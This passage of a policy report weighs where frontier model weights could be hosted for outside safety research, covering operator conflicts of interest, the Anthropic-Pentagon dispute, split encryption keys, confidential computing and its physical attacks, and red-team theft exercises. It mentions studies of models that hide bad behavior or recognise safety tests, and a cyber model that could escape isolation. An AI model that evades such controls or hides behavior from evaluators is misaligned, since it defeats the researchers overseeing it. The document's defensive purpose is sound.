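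## Dependence on the operator, and neutrality

The operator can interrupt a deposit no matter who pays for it, and the operator's owner may profit from what the researchers find. A deposit depends on its operator to the extent that the operator can stop the service, raise its price or change its terms. An operator is neutral if neither it nor its owner gains from a particular outcome. A neutral operator is not always dependable, and a dependable one is not always neutral. A small cloud company with no stake in any developer may be neutral and still go bankrupt within a year. Amazon will almost certainly still be renting out machines in 2030, but it owns a large stake in one developer and competes with all of them.

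A depositor also has to ask toward whom the host should be neutral:

- **Rival developers.** Nobody at the host or operator should use what they learn about the depositor's methods, or pass it on.
- **The depositor.** Damaging results should come out on the same terms as flattering ones.
- **Governments.** The host should hand over weights or change the research only when the law requires it, and should tell the depositor if the law allows.
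- **Researchers.** Admission should follow published criteria and not depend on whether an applicant is friendly to the developer.

### What the cloud companies own

Amazon and Google became Anthropic's largest outside shareholders when it went public on November 19, 2026. Amazon's stake is 14.7% and Google's is 13.7%, and Amazon could reach 23.8% by converting the rest of its notes into shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. These shares generally carry no votes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reported that a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the voting power. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reported that seven suppliers, including Microsoft and Nvidia, agreed to buy $26 billion of the same non-voting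 stock.

Anthropic, in turn, has committed to pay AWS $110 billion or more through April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Cloud marketplaces, where companies such as Amazon resell Anthropic's models, brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. A depositor that relies on the operator for sales may hesitate to enforce a hosting contract against it.

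Microsoft's position with OpenAI is similar. Under terms the two companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI and could use its models and products until 2032, and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Later funding rounds have probably reduced Microsoft's stake.

| Operator | Stake in developers | Its own models |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.7% of Anthropic | Nova |
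| Google | 13.7% of Anthropic | Gemini |
| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, and some Anthropic stock | MAI |
| Oracle | No large stake publicly known, but OpenAI is a major customer | No frontier model |

Asianet Newsable calculates that Amazon gains or loses about $1.9 billion for each one-dollar move in Anthropic's share price. That is about a thousand times the yearly rent for two B200 servers in GovCloud, which is about $1.8 million. A study showing that Claude conceals dangerous behavior could plausibly move the price by a dollar.

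But Amazon would also need a way to affect the study. If the company only supplies machines, and a separate host admits the researchers and reviews their papers, Amazon has only crude options, such as ending the rental, raising the price or being slow to fix faults. If customers learned that Amazon had done this to suppress research, many with no interest in AI would worry about their own data. Its stake matters much more if Amazon is also the host, or if its staff see results before publication.

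OpenAI or Google would have a different worry about Amazon, because they would be leaving their weights in a competitor's building. Developers already accept this kind of exposure, though. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reported that Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion through 2029 on computing from SpaceX's AI subsidiary, which makes Grok. Three months before the companies announced the deal, SpaceX's owner, Elon Musk, had publicly called Claude "misanthropic and evil". A depositor looking for two servers can be choosier than Anthropic, which badly needed chips.

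Under the SpaceX contract, either side may cancel on 90 days' written notice from early 2027. Opening a new enclave takes an estimated three to twelve months, so a depositor with a 90-day clause could lose its host before the next one was ready. A year's notice, with the price fixed for that year, would be safer.

### Why moving is hard

Even with a year's notice, a host may find it hard to leave its operator. In a cloud, much of this lock-in comes from security features.

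Each provider has its own system of identities and permissions, which records who may open a file, start a machine or use a key. The host can't copy these rules to another provider, so its staff must rewrite and test them. A single mistake could let a researcher open the weight files directly.

Encryption keys are another obstacle to changing clouds. A cloud's key service normally keeps the master key inside the provider's hardware and never releases it. This protects the key from theft, but it also prevents the host from taking the key to another cloud. The host would have to decrypt every file in the old cloud and encrypt it again for the new one. It can avoid this by generating the key itself and importing it, or by keeping the key in its own device outside the cloud. If it uses its own device, a fault in that device would stop the research.

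The egress limit makes a deposit harder to move than ordinary data. At 60 kbit/s, transferring the 2 TB model out over the network would take more than eight years. To change hosts, the depositor would have to deliver a fresh copy to the new host while the old host deleted its own. Fine-tuned copies are harder to move, since researchers would have to train them again or staff would have to carry them out on encrypted disks under guard.

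Weights can be used on any maker's accelerators, but programs written for one maker's chips often don't work on another's. Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU chips need different software from Nvidia's, and researchers have written most interpretability tools for Nvidia chips. Chips also round numbers differently, so repeating an experiment on another type may give slightly different results. A host that stays with Nvidia can switch providers more easily because most clouds and universities offer Nvidia chips. It still depends on Nvidia, but a chip maker can't easily cut off access to a machine the host already owns.

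The new system then needs its own assessment, because approval of the old enclave doesn't cover it. A private host pays its assessor again, while a classified host needs a new decision from the responsible officials.

The Pentagon's removal of Claude is some evidence of how long a change can take. On March 5, 2026, its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by the start of September. On September 11, officials told Vincent that about a tenth of the classified work still had to move, although they had fast-tracked the migration. Replacing a model in many military systems is a bigger job than moving one deposit, but the Pentagon also had far more money and staff than a safety nonprofit would.

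### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The removal order followed a disagreement over two contract terms, described most fully in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

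Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons, and that the law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance. The department held that a private company should not decide which lawful military uses were acceptable. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, also said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defended the department's position for a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, arguing that a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses of a mission-critical product creates uncertainty for the people who depend on it.

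| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 24 | War Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel its services. |
| February 27 | President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. |
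| March 3 | Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. |
| March 26 | Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocked the presidential order, Hegseth's directive and one of the designations. |
| April 8 | The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation. |
| August 27 | Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. |
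| September 25 | The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. |
| October 13 | Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case. |

The laws behind the two designations define a supply chain risk differently. The law before Lin concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a military system. She found that Anthropic did not fit that definition, and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it. The government had at first suggested that Anthropic might disable Claude during military operations, but by the time of the ruling it had largely dropped the claim that the company had a backdoor.

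The law before the D.C. Circuit covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, whatever its reasons. The majority also found that the contract dispute led to the removal, not Anthropic's public statements. The two courts disagree on that point. Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced contract restrictions the government disliked.

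The case was still open in late November, after the government asked the full court on November 18 not to rehear it (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and the work contractors do for it, but the ruling does not impose a government-wide ban on Anthropic. On December 3 the company was among those that met administration officials about the White House accord on AI (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

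### What the dispute means for weights on government machines

Nobody in the California case disputed that Anthropic loses technical control of a model once the government has it. Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see what users ask it, and only the contract limits how the government uses it. A depositor with a government host would be in the same position. The court order does not record any breach of the two restrictions. The department wanted the restrictions lifted, and when Anthropic refused, the department removed the company. The contract apparently limited what the government did with Claude, but it could not make the government keep working with Anthropic.

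After the president's order, NNSA told its teams to "pause work" that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. A safety group studying Claude at a weapons laboratory would probably also have had to stop within days, because of a dispute it had no part in.

Private hosts that hold defense contracts are also exposed. Lin found that Hegseth had no authority to ban all business with Anthropic, but the government can still forbid contractors to use its products "as part of the performance of" a federal contract. According to National Law Review, it is unclear how far this restriction extends into shared systems, and some contractors may drop Anthropic entirely to be safe. Many universities and all the large cloud companies do defense work, so their lawyers might advise them to turn down a deposit that the rules allow.

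The D.C. Circuit's reasoning also creates a problem for a common safety measure, a switch that lets the depositor delete every copy remotely. National Law Review points out that under the ruling, a supplier that can cut off a product for non-payment could count as a supply chain risk, because it could "deny" the government access. A deletion switch seems to give the depositor much the same power. The law applies to products that agencies buy for certain sensitive systems, so a copy used only for outside safety research probably isn't covered. A copy that government staff also use for their own work, as Los Alamos uses o3, might be, which is another reason to keep the research copy separate.

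MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials, who served under both parties, asked the court to reconsider. They argued that developers would stop adding safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to exclusion. Thayer's point about reliability still has force where soldiers depend on a model during an operation, but much less where the only users are researchers, who can wait a week during a legal dispute.

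### Legal powers that could compel access

Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that allows the president to require companies to put defense orders ahead of others. He never used it against Anthropic, so no court has decided whether it could force a developer to hand over weights or supply a model without restrictions. Under the rules for priority orders, a company may generally refuse an order for something it doesn't supply. A developer that has never given its weights to anyone could rely on that exception, but having already placed copies on government machines would weaken its argument. Congress renews the act for limited periods, so a depositor should check which parts are in force.

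If weights are on private machines, investigators can ask a judge for a search warrant and serve it on the operator. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US providers must produce data they control even if they store it abroad. A judge can also order the provider not to tell its customer. But a warrant requires probable cause to believe that the files are evidence of a crime, so it would be a poor way for the government to obtain a model just because the model was useful. An emergency doesn't by itself allow the president to seize private property either. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to take over the steel mills without Congress.

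An agency that holds the weights on its own computers needs none of these powers. Its staff could copy the files, and the depositor would have to rely on the contract, laws against disclosing trade secrets, and a lawsuit that would most likely end in monetary compensation. Storing the weights abroad would only change which government the depositor has to worry about. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, for example, can require communications companies to help carry out warrants.

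### Laboratories and their contractors

The Energy Department has the final say over a deposit of model weights at one of its laboratories because it pays nearly all the costs. The contractor that runs the laboratory hires the staff, including the director, and earns a fee that depends partly on how the department rates its performance. The contract incorporates the department's rules, so a contractor that ignored an instruction to stop a project would risk losing its fee and eventually the contract.

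Triad, the contractor at Los Alamos, belongs to Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California. It took over in November 2018 under a contract that can last ten years if NNSA uses every option. A three-year deposit starting in 2027 could therefore outlast Triad's contract. The risk is modest because most employees normally stay when a laboratory changes contractors. The agreement should still bind the successor, or the depositor should sign with the department directly.

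Federal rules help keep the laboratories neutral toward companies. Most are federally funded research and development centers, which must operate with "objectivity and independence" and avoid organizational conflicts of interest. Los Alamos, for example, has no share price to protect and no commercial model to sell. However, the same rules require each center to give "full disclosure of its affairs to the sponsoring agency", so a laboratory can be neutral between OpenAI and Google but can't keep either company's secrets from the government.

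### Universities and their funders

Universities depend on the federal government for research grants. In March 2025 the Trump administration canceled about $400 million in grants and contracts at Columbia University, saying it had failed to protect Jewish students from harassment. In July Columbia agreed to pay more than $220 million and accept an outside monitor, and the government restored most of the canceled funding. When Harvard refused the administration's demands on hiring, admissions and governance, the government froze about $2.2 billion of its funding in April, and Harvard sued. A federal judge ruled in September that the freeze was unlawful retaliation, and the government later appealed.

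Neither dispute concerned AI. Harvard's win shows that a university can resist, but its researchers went without the money for months, and a smaller university might not survive that long. A host in that position might drop a controversial deposit to protect its medical school's grants. NDIF depends on a single federal agency, the National Science Foundation.

Gifts from industry create a subtler pressure. Joan Donovan, who studied online misinformation at Harvard, alleged in 2023 that the university had shut down her project to please Meta. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, and his wife, Priscilla Chan, had pledged Harvard $500 million for an AI institute through their foundation. Harvard denied the allegation and said the project had ended because it had no faculty member to lead it. Outsiders can't easily settle such a dispute, which is itself a problem for a host whose value depends on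 people trusting its results.

Donated computing can have a similar effect. A lab that relies on a developer's free API credits for most of its work has a reason to judge that developer's model leniently. A university can reduce the problem by taking chips or credits from several competing companies and publishing the terms. It could also bar people whose salaries the depositor pays from reviewing papers about the deposited model.

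### Contracts, split keys and joint boards

Every host depends on someone, so a depositor might reasonably write neutrality into the arrangement instead of looking for a neutral owner. The table gives a rough judgment of how each kind of host compares without such measures.

| Host | Toward rival developers | Toward the depositor | Toward governments | Toward researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud company | Weak | Weak if it owns part of the depositor | Fair, since it can contest an order in court | Good |
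| Federal agency | Good | Fair, but it may be a customer or an opponent | None | Weak, because of clearances |
| National laboratory | Good | Fair, but it may rely on the model | Weak | Weak on classified machines |
| University | Good | Depends on gifts and credits | Fair, but exposed through grants | Good |

A contract can deal with most of the commercial problems by setting the notice period and price, forbidding the operator from using the weights for itself, and keeping its staff from seeing results before publication. A company that broke these promises would face damages and lose other customers. Contracts work less well against a government, which can cancel for its own convenience and has legal powers no company has.

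Splitting the encryption key among several parties protects the stored weights even if one of them breaks its promises. A common method, secret sharing, can divide the key among three holders so that any two can rebuild it. The key is treated as a number, the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets one point on the line. Two holders can combine their points to find the line and so the key. One point alone reveals nothing about the key, because a line through it could cross the axis at any height.

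A small example uses arithmetic that wraps around at 11, as a clock does at 12. Suppose the key is 7 and the slope, chosen at random, is 3. Adding the slope to the key once, twice and three times gives the three holders' points, which are 10, 2 (13 minus 11) and 5 (16 minus 11). The first two holders subtract 10 from 2 and get −8, which wraps around to 3, the slope. They then subtract 3 from 10 to get the key, 7. A real key has about 77 digits.

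The depositor, the host and an independent trustee could each hold a share of the decryption key. The operator would hold none, so it could not decrypt the files on its disks. The depositor could not block the research alone, because the host and trustee could still rebuild the key. If any two holders destroyed their shares, the stored weights would become unreadable, even if the operator had kept a hidden copy. The depositor and trustee could therefore end a deposit without the host's cooperation.

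If all three shares were required instead of any two, no two holders could collude, but any one of them could stop the work, which would bring back the dependence the split was meant to remove. The holders should also be in different places and under different legal jurisdictions. A US court could order two American holders to produce their shares, but it would have more trouble compelling a trustee in Switzerland. A weapons laboratory, however, would be unlikely to accept a foreign trustee.

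Split keys protect the weights only in storage, because the machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Confidential computing partly protects them while the model runs. The machine that combines the key shares also needs protection, since anyone watching it would see the whole key. The usual solution is a tamper-resistant device that rebuilds the key internally and never releases it.

A joint board would make decisions that can't be settled with keys, such as admitting a research group, settling a publication dispute or moving to another operator. It might have one member from the depositor, one from the host, two elected by outside researchers and a chair acceptable to all. Three votes could approve a project, so the depositor alone could not block one. The members should serve fixed terms, with their pay set aside at the start.

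Such a board would be more independent than the oversight developers are now setting up for themselves. CNA reports that signatories of the White House accord will aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review its compliance by January 31, 2027. They also agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. Those committees will answer to the company under review, whereas a deposit's board could include people the developer did not choose and could not dismiss.

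Anthropic's non-voting shares show the limits of dividing up control. Amazon has no ordinary vote in the company, but it still gains or loses billions with the share price. Similarly, a board or a split key would limit the operator's ability to act on its motives without changing them. That is probably enough for a private cloud or a university, but not for a government host, because the board would have no authority over officials who classified a finding or ordered work to stop. With a government host, the depositor's best protection is to have a second approved host ready and keep a complete copy of the research records it may lawfully hold, so that an order to one host does not end the project.

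## Choosing a host, combining hosts and testing before the deposit

Every candidate has at least one serious weakness, so the depositor needs a way of choosing that rules out any host with a disqualifying weakness, whatever its strengths.

### The procedure

1. Write down the security floor, which is the lowest security level the depositor will accept for this model. Write down the research the deposit must allow and who will do it.
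2. Strike out every host that falls below the floor or can't admit the researchers.
3. Score the remaining hosts from 1 to 5 on usability, cost, independence from the operator, and neutrality, with 5 the best.
4. Give each criterion a weight so that the weights add up to 100%. A host's total is *(usability weight × usability score) + (cost weight × cost score)*, and so on for the other two.
5. Change the weights and see whether another host wins.
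6. Test the winner before sending it anything valuable.

Security is a minimum requirement rather than a fifth score because, if it counted toward a total, a cheap, friendly host could score well even if a foreign intelligence service could easily steal the weights.

The list of options should always include leaving the weights with the developer. This creates no second copy, so the floor doesn't apply in the same way. The developer's weak points are independence and neutrality.

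The security levels below are this report's judgments from earlier sections. A host that might barely reach the minimum level stays on the list until an attack exercise determines whether it does.

| Host | Probable level | Older model, SL2 floor | Current model, SL4 floor | GPT-6 Astra, SL5 floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared university or open-science machine | About SL2 | Out, because other users share its storage | Out | Out |
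| University enclave | SL2 to SL3 | In | Out | Out |
| FedRAMP High region rented by a nonprofit | SL3 | In | Out | Out |
| Secret cloud region with added protections | Close to SL4 | In | In, if tests confirm it | Out |
| Classified laboratory machine | SL3 to SL4 | In | In, with the same protections | Out |

### An older model for read-only interpretability

Suppose a closed model with 200 billion weights is several years old, and freely downloadable models match it. Researchers want to read its activations but not change it, so there will be no fine-tuned copies to guard. The depositor sets SL2 as the minimum security level and, to protect the architecture, requires that no other project can access the storage.

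The model takes up 400 GB, so one server with eight accelerators is enough. At the prices given earlier, a university would pay about $130,000 a year to buy and power an H200 server, and a nonprofit would pay about $900,000 a year to rent a B200 server in GovCloud.

| Host | Usability | Cost | Independence | Neutrality | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University enclave | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.75 |
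| FedRAMP High region rented by a nonprofit | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Developer's own servers | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Classified laboratory machine | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

The university enclave, ideally running a service like NDIF's, scores highest. This result is robust to changes in the weights. If the other three criteria are weighted equally, the rented region ranks first only when usability gets more than 57% of the total weight, and the developer only when cost gets more than two-thirds. The laboratory scores lower than the university on every criterion, so no weighting can put it ahead.

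Changes in the facts could alter the choice of host more easily than changes in how the criteria are weighted. For a six-month deposit, renting makes more sense than buying. An enclave that admits only US persons won't work for a team with foreign members. A university that can't pay for overnight monitoring fails the minimum requirements, regardless of its documentation. If a developer offered activations through its API on fair terms, many read-only studies would not need a deposit.

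### A current model for fine-tuning by an international team

Suppose eight researchers in London, Berlin and Berkeley want to fine-tune a model that its developer currently sells. They would write their own loss functions to see whether training can hide a bad behavior without removing it. No downloadable model matches this one, but its developer hasn't given it the highest danger rating, so the host would need to meet at least SL4.

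Only a Secret region or a classified laboratory machine, each with added protections, might meet that minimum, and most of the team could not get a clearance for either. That leaves no suitable host, so the weights should stay with the developer. The team would send its data and training code to the developer, whose staff would review them, and every fine-tuned copy would remain on the developer's servers.

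This answer is uncomfortable because the company under study would control the study. The contract should keep the same version of the model available for the whole project, set a time limit for reviewing code, and let an outsider settle disputes about publication. The developer's own security may also be below SL4, but that doesn't strengthen the case for a deposit, since a thief could still go after the developer's copy.

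Several things would reverse the choice:

- A private host builds a guarded reading room beside its own isolated machines and passes an attack exercise at SL4. It could admit all eight researchers without clearances, subject to export law.
- The developer refuses custom fine-tuning or insists on a veto over papers. The team would then do better with an older model at a university.
- Downloadable models catch up. The floor would fall, and a university enclave or a rented FedRAMP High region would be secure enough.

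The last is probably most likely. A team that can wait a year may get a more independent host simply because the model has aged.

### A model at its developer's highest cyber level

GPT-6 Astra is a real example of a model its developer considers exceptionally dangerous. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached Critical, its highest level of cyber capability, and it confirmed the rating on September 1. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

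Two days later OpenAI released the model broadly, with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Theft still matters when so many people can use a model, because customers use it behind OpenAI's filters and monitoring, which a thief would escape. The minimum should be SL5, which no host reaches.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet its new controls, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger encryption of the weights and more monitoring. Any host would need controls at least as strong from the first day.

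The model is also a threat to the machines it runs on. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for vetted security teams. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that it helped write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The figures come from OpenAI, and outsiders have verified little of this. Still, most research computers run Linux, so a host should assume that such a model could escape ordinary software isolation, especially after researchers have removed its refusals.

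Astra's weights should therefore stay with OpenAI, and outsiders should get deeper access there. Scores and weights play no part in this choice, because no other host is left to compare. Three developments could change it:

- Someone builds and tests a facility that meets SL5.
- Downloadable models reach the same level, so that a stolen copy adds little.
- A government agency already holds Astra's weights on a classified machine. A cleared team could then study that copy without creating another, although the agency would control the work.

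### A university or nonprofit inside an accredited cloud

A depositor can split hosting between organizations. A university or nonprofit can rent machines in a FedRAMP High region, admit the researchers and review their code, while the cloud company guards the building. This suits an older model when the host has good researchers but no secure machine room. It also keeps the cloud company out of decisions about publication, and a split encryption key would prevent it from reading the stored files.

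The danger lies in tasks that neither the provider nor the tenant handles. If an alarm goes off because someone copied a disk image, the provider may think the tenant made a backup, and the tenant may think the provider was doing maintenance. The agreement should assign every task, down to who looks at each alarm, to one named organization.

International teams could also split the work between a university and a classified machine. Uncleared members would write and debug programs on an open model, and a cleared colleague would run the finished programs on the deposited model. Everyone could see the results after review. Each round might take weeks, and the uncleared members could not explore the deposited model themselves, so the arrangement fits a study with a fixed plan much better than an open-ended one.

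### Confidential computing

Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in a computer's memory while a program uses it, so that the operator of the machine can't read it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how this could protect a model that runs on someone else's hardware:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the key in a key service, a system that releases keys only under set conditions.
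2. The host's machine starts a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that even the machine's operating system can't look into.
3. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program in the TEE and signs it, which is the attestation mentioned earlier.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved one. If they match, it encrypts the key so that only that TEE can read it.
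5. The TEE decrypts the weights and runs the model. Only the results leave, through a channel that the developer has approved.

The AI chips need their own protected memory too, or the weights would be exposed on the way to them.

The security of this arrangement depends on who controls the key service. The cloud company's own service is the most convenient, but someone who took over the customer's administrator account could then change the release rules and decrypt everything. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's 2024 recommendations as requiring, for SL4 and above, that the key be created inside the TEE and never leave it, which is harder to build.

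They also left fine-tuning and interpretability out of their design, but a later trial suggests that at least some interpretability work is possible. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the Brussels think tank Pour Demain recorded activations from GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, inside TEEs on eight H200 chips. Confidential computing slowed the work by 33% to 38%, compared with about 5% to 7% for ordinary use of a model.

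Most of the difference comes from how researchers read a model's activations. Normally the chip records the steps for producing a token and replays them as a block. The tool for reading activations has to interrupt those steps, so the CPU must send them one at a time, and encryption delays each exchange. In one set of timings, running without the replay was about 3.5 times slower even without confidential computing. Researchers who already accept that slowdown will probably accept a further slowdown of a third.

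Attestation can also protect the researchers by showing them that they are testing the agreed model and not a better-behaved substitute, which would help the international team working on a developer's servers. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which sells the system, and the trial apparently involved no closed developer with weights to protect. The trial is good evidence that the tools run, but not that the system would stop a determined thief.

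The main problem is someone with physical access to the machine. In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses a small device placed between a memory chip and its slot. The attacker must also control the operating system. According to SecurityWeek, the parts cost under $1,000, and the attack defeats current protections from Intel and AMD as well as the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips. An earlier device from the Belgian university KU Leuven cost less than 50 euros.

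An attacker who can forge attestation might not need to read the deposited weights out of memory bit by bit. The attacker could present a machine they control as an approved one, and the key service would send it the key.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the company considers such physical attacks outside the scope of its protections. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is the threat these systems are supposed to handle. His objection is strong for a deposit because the operator's technicians can reach the machines every day. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that chip makers gave up resistance to physical attacks to keep the technology fast, so customers still have to trust the cloud company to guard its hardware.

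*When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) lists other gaps, including leaks through timing and through data left behind in AI chips, and malicious code that entered a program before anyone took its fingerprint. An old program with a known flaw is also a risk, because its fingerprint may still be on the approved list.

Confidential computing is therefore useful in a guarded building but cannot adequately replace one. It would make a rented FedRAMP High region considerably safer against stolen passwords and remote administrators, but it would not alone raise the region to SL4. A depositor can reduce the remaining risk by releasing the key only to listed machines and keeping the key service offline except during scheduled sessions. Identifying those machines requires more than attestation, such as a private line to one known room.

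A stronger device, the secure weight module, may come later. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, describe it as sealed hardware that would store the weights, do all the computing and offer only a few fixed operations. They think it is probably several years from production, and much research would not fit within those operations.

### RAND's secure inference data center

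RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes SL5 facilities that would only run finished models and are designed around the same idea. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, which have a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so data can physically travel only one way. Engineers would also use formal methods to prove mathematically that the most important parts behave as specified.

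One-way links make an intruder's job much harder. Prompts could enter by one link and answers leave by another. An intruder who got malicious code in could not hold an ordinary two-way connection to it, and data could leave only through the answer link, which staff can keep narrow and inspect.

In the talk slides *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer (of RAND) and Young (2026) describe a facility with fixed software, no networking, restricted deliveries and as few people on site as possible. They accepted that it would work intermittently and respond late. They also concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system has limited upside. If that is right, a Secret cloud region can't reach SL5 just by adding more protections.

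Fixed software restricts research because a proof covers one exact program, so any change means checking it again. The researchers in the earlier example tried 40 versions of their programs, and each would be a change to the facility. Fine-tuning also requires writing new weights, which a system built only to run a finished model does not need to allow. Even the SL5 draft standard, which bans interactive coding near the weights, lets researchers submit new programs.

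Some studies would still be possible. A team could send a million prompts and analyze the answers, or use probes and recording tools that the engineers had built in from the start. If the designers added a general way to read any layer's activations, the team could also do much of the read-only work in the first case, but this would require a strict egress limit.

RAND says proven technologies are enough to build such a facility today, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND also urges others to start detailed design and prototyping, so probably no such facility can accept a deposit yet. For a model like Astra, this kind of facility is the most promising long-term host for behavioral research, but not for fine-tuning.

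### Tests before the weights move

After choosing a host, the depositor should test it without risking the real model. The host can load an openly downloadable model of about the same size and treat it as if it were secret. Small changes to a few of the test model's weights would make any copy found later recognizable. The test model should go through the same locks, encryption and accelerators as the real weights.

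The depositor needs **the assessor's full report**, not just a certificate or summary letter. The report should list the systems examined, the flaws found, the fixes still outstanding and the tests performed. Gekker and colleagues recommend that auditors test how controls work in practice as well as read the documentation, and that they sell no other services to the organization they audit. The host fails if the assessor never looked at the machines that will hold the weights, if serious flaws have stayed open past their deadlines, or if the assessor's evidence is mostly policy documents. If a classified host can't hand over its report, a cleared person working for the depositor should read it on site. If the host refuses that too, the depositor should treat the report as missing.

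The depositor hires an independent team to try to steal the dummy weights from the finished system. To imitate a strong attacker, Gekker and colleagues would give such a team insider credentials, network access that simulates an unknown flaw, physical access to the building and knowledge of the design. Most of the host's staff should not know when the exercise starts.

Having the team try to extract 1% of the file is a good way to check the egress limit. For the 2 TB model that is 20 GB, which takes about a month to send at 60 kbit/s. If the team gets it out over the network in a day, the limit isn't working. The host also fails if nobody notices the team, or if the rules of the exercise exclude its riskiest parts. Cloud companies generally let customers attack their own rented systems but not the provider's, so an exercise in a cloud may leave out the management network. The provider would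 have to agree to a broader exercise or show comparable results of its own.

Gekker and colleagues say that no commercial team can fully imitate the best-resourced states, so passing the exercise can support a claim of SL3 or SL4 but not SL5. Some of them work for Irregular, which sells this kind of test, but this admission runs against their commercial interest. Government teams could do better, though a private depositor can't count on getting one. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) sketches three ways to enforce security standards on AI developers, and only the strictest includes government penetration tests.

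The contract should set deadlines for repairs before the exercise begins. Gekker and colleagues suggest two weeks for urgent flaws and four for high-priority ones, followed by a second test.

**A trial research project.** Two or three outside researchers should run a real study on the dummy model, with the egress limit and every review in force. The earlier study of whether a model recognizes safety tests would do, since it involves new software, activations, fine-tuning and a result that is hard to inspect. The depositor records how long each step takes. If the six-week study takes five months, the host has not delivered the usability it promised. The host has also failed if the study finishes on time because staff skipped reviews or gave someone a private way around the limit, since rules broken during a trial will not hold through three years of deadlines.

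The host should sign an incident-notice agreement promising to telephone the depositor within a fixed time, such as 24 hours, of suspecting a break-in, because confirmation can take weeks. The agreement should cover the operator's incidents as well as the host's, and name the person who can cut off access to the key without asking a committee. The depositor can test it by reporting an imaginary theft on a Saturday night and timing how long the host takes to shut down the system. The drill could fail because nobody answers the phone, the duty officer has no authority to act, or the operator's contract requires notice only after its lawyers have approved it. At a classified site, officials may forbid the host to report an incident at all. The depositor should know this before deciding, because a drill won't reveal it.

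In an exit test, the host deletes the dummy model, including its fine-tuned copies and backups, and proves it. Good proof would include a record of every copy ever made, a witnessed wipe or destruction of the disks, and the destruction of the decryption key. The depositor then searches the storage and backups for the marked numbers and tries to obtain the key with the old program. The host fails if a marked copy turns up, if it can't account for every copy in its records, or if the key service still responds to the old program. The last fault is easy to miss because a retired program usually stops running long before anyone takes it off the approved list.

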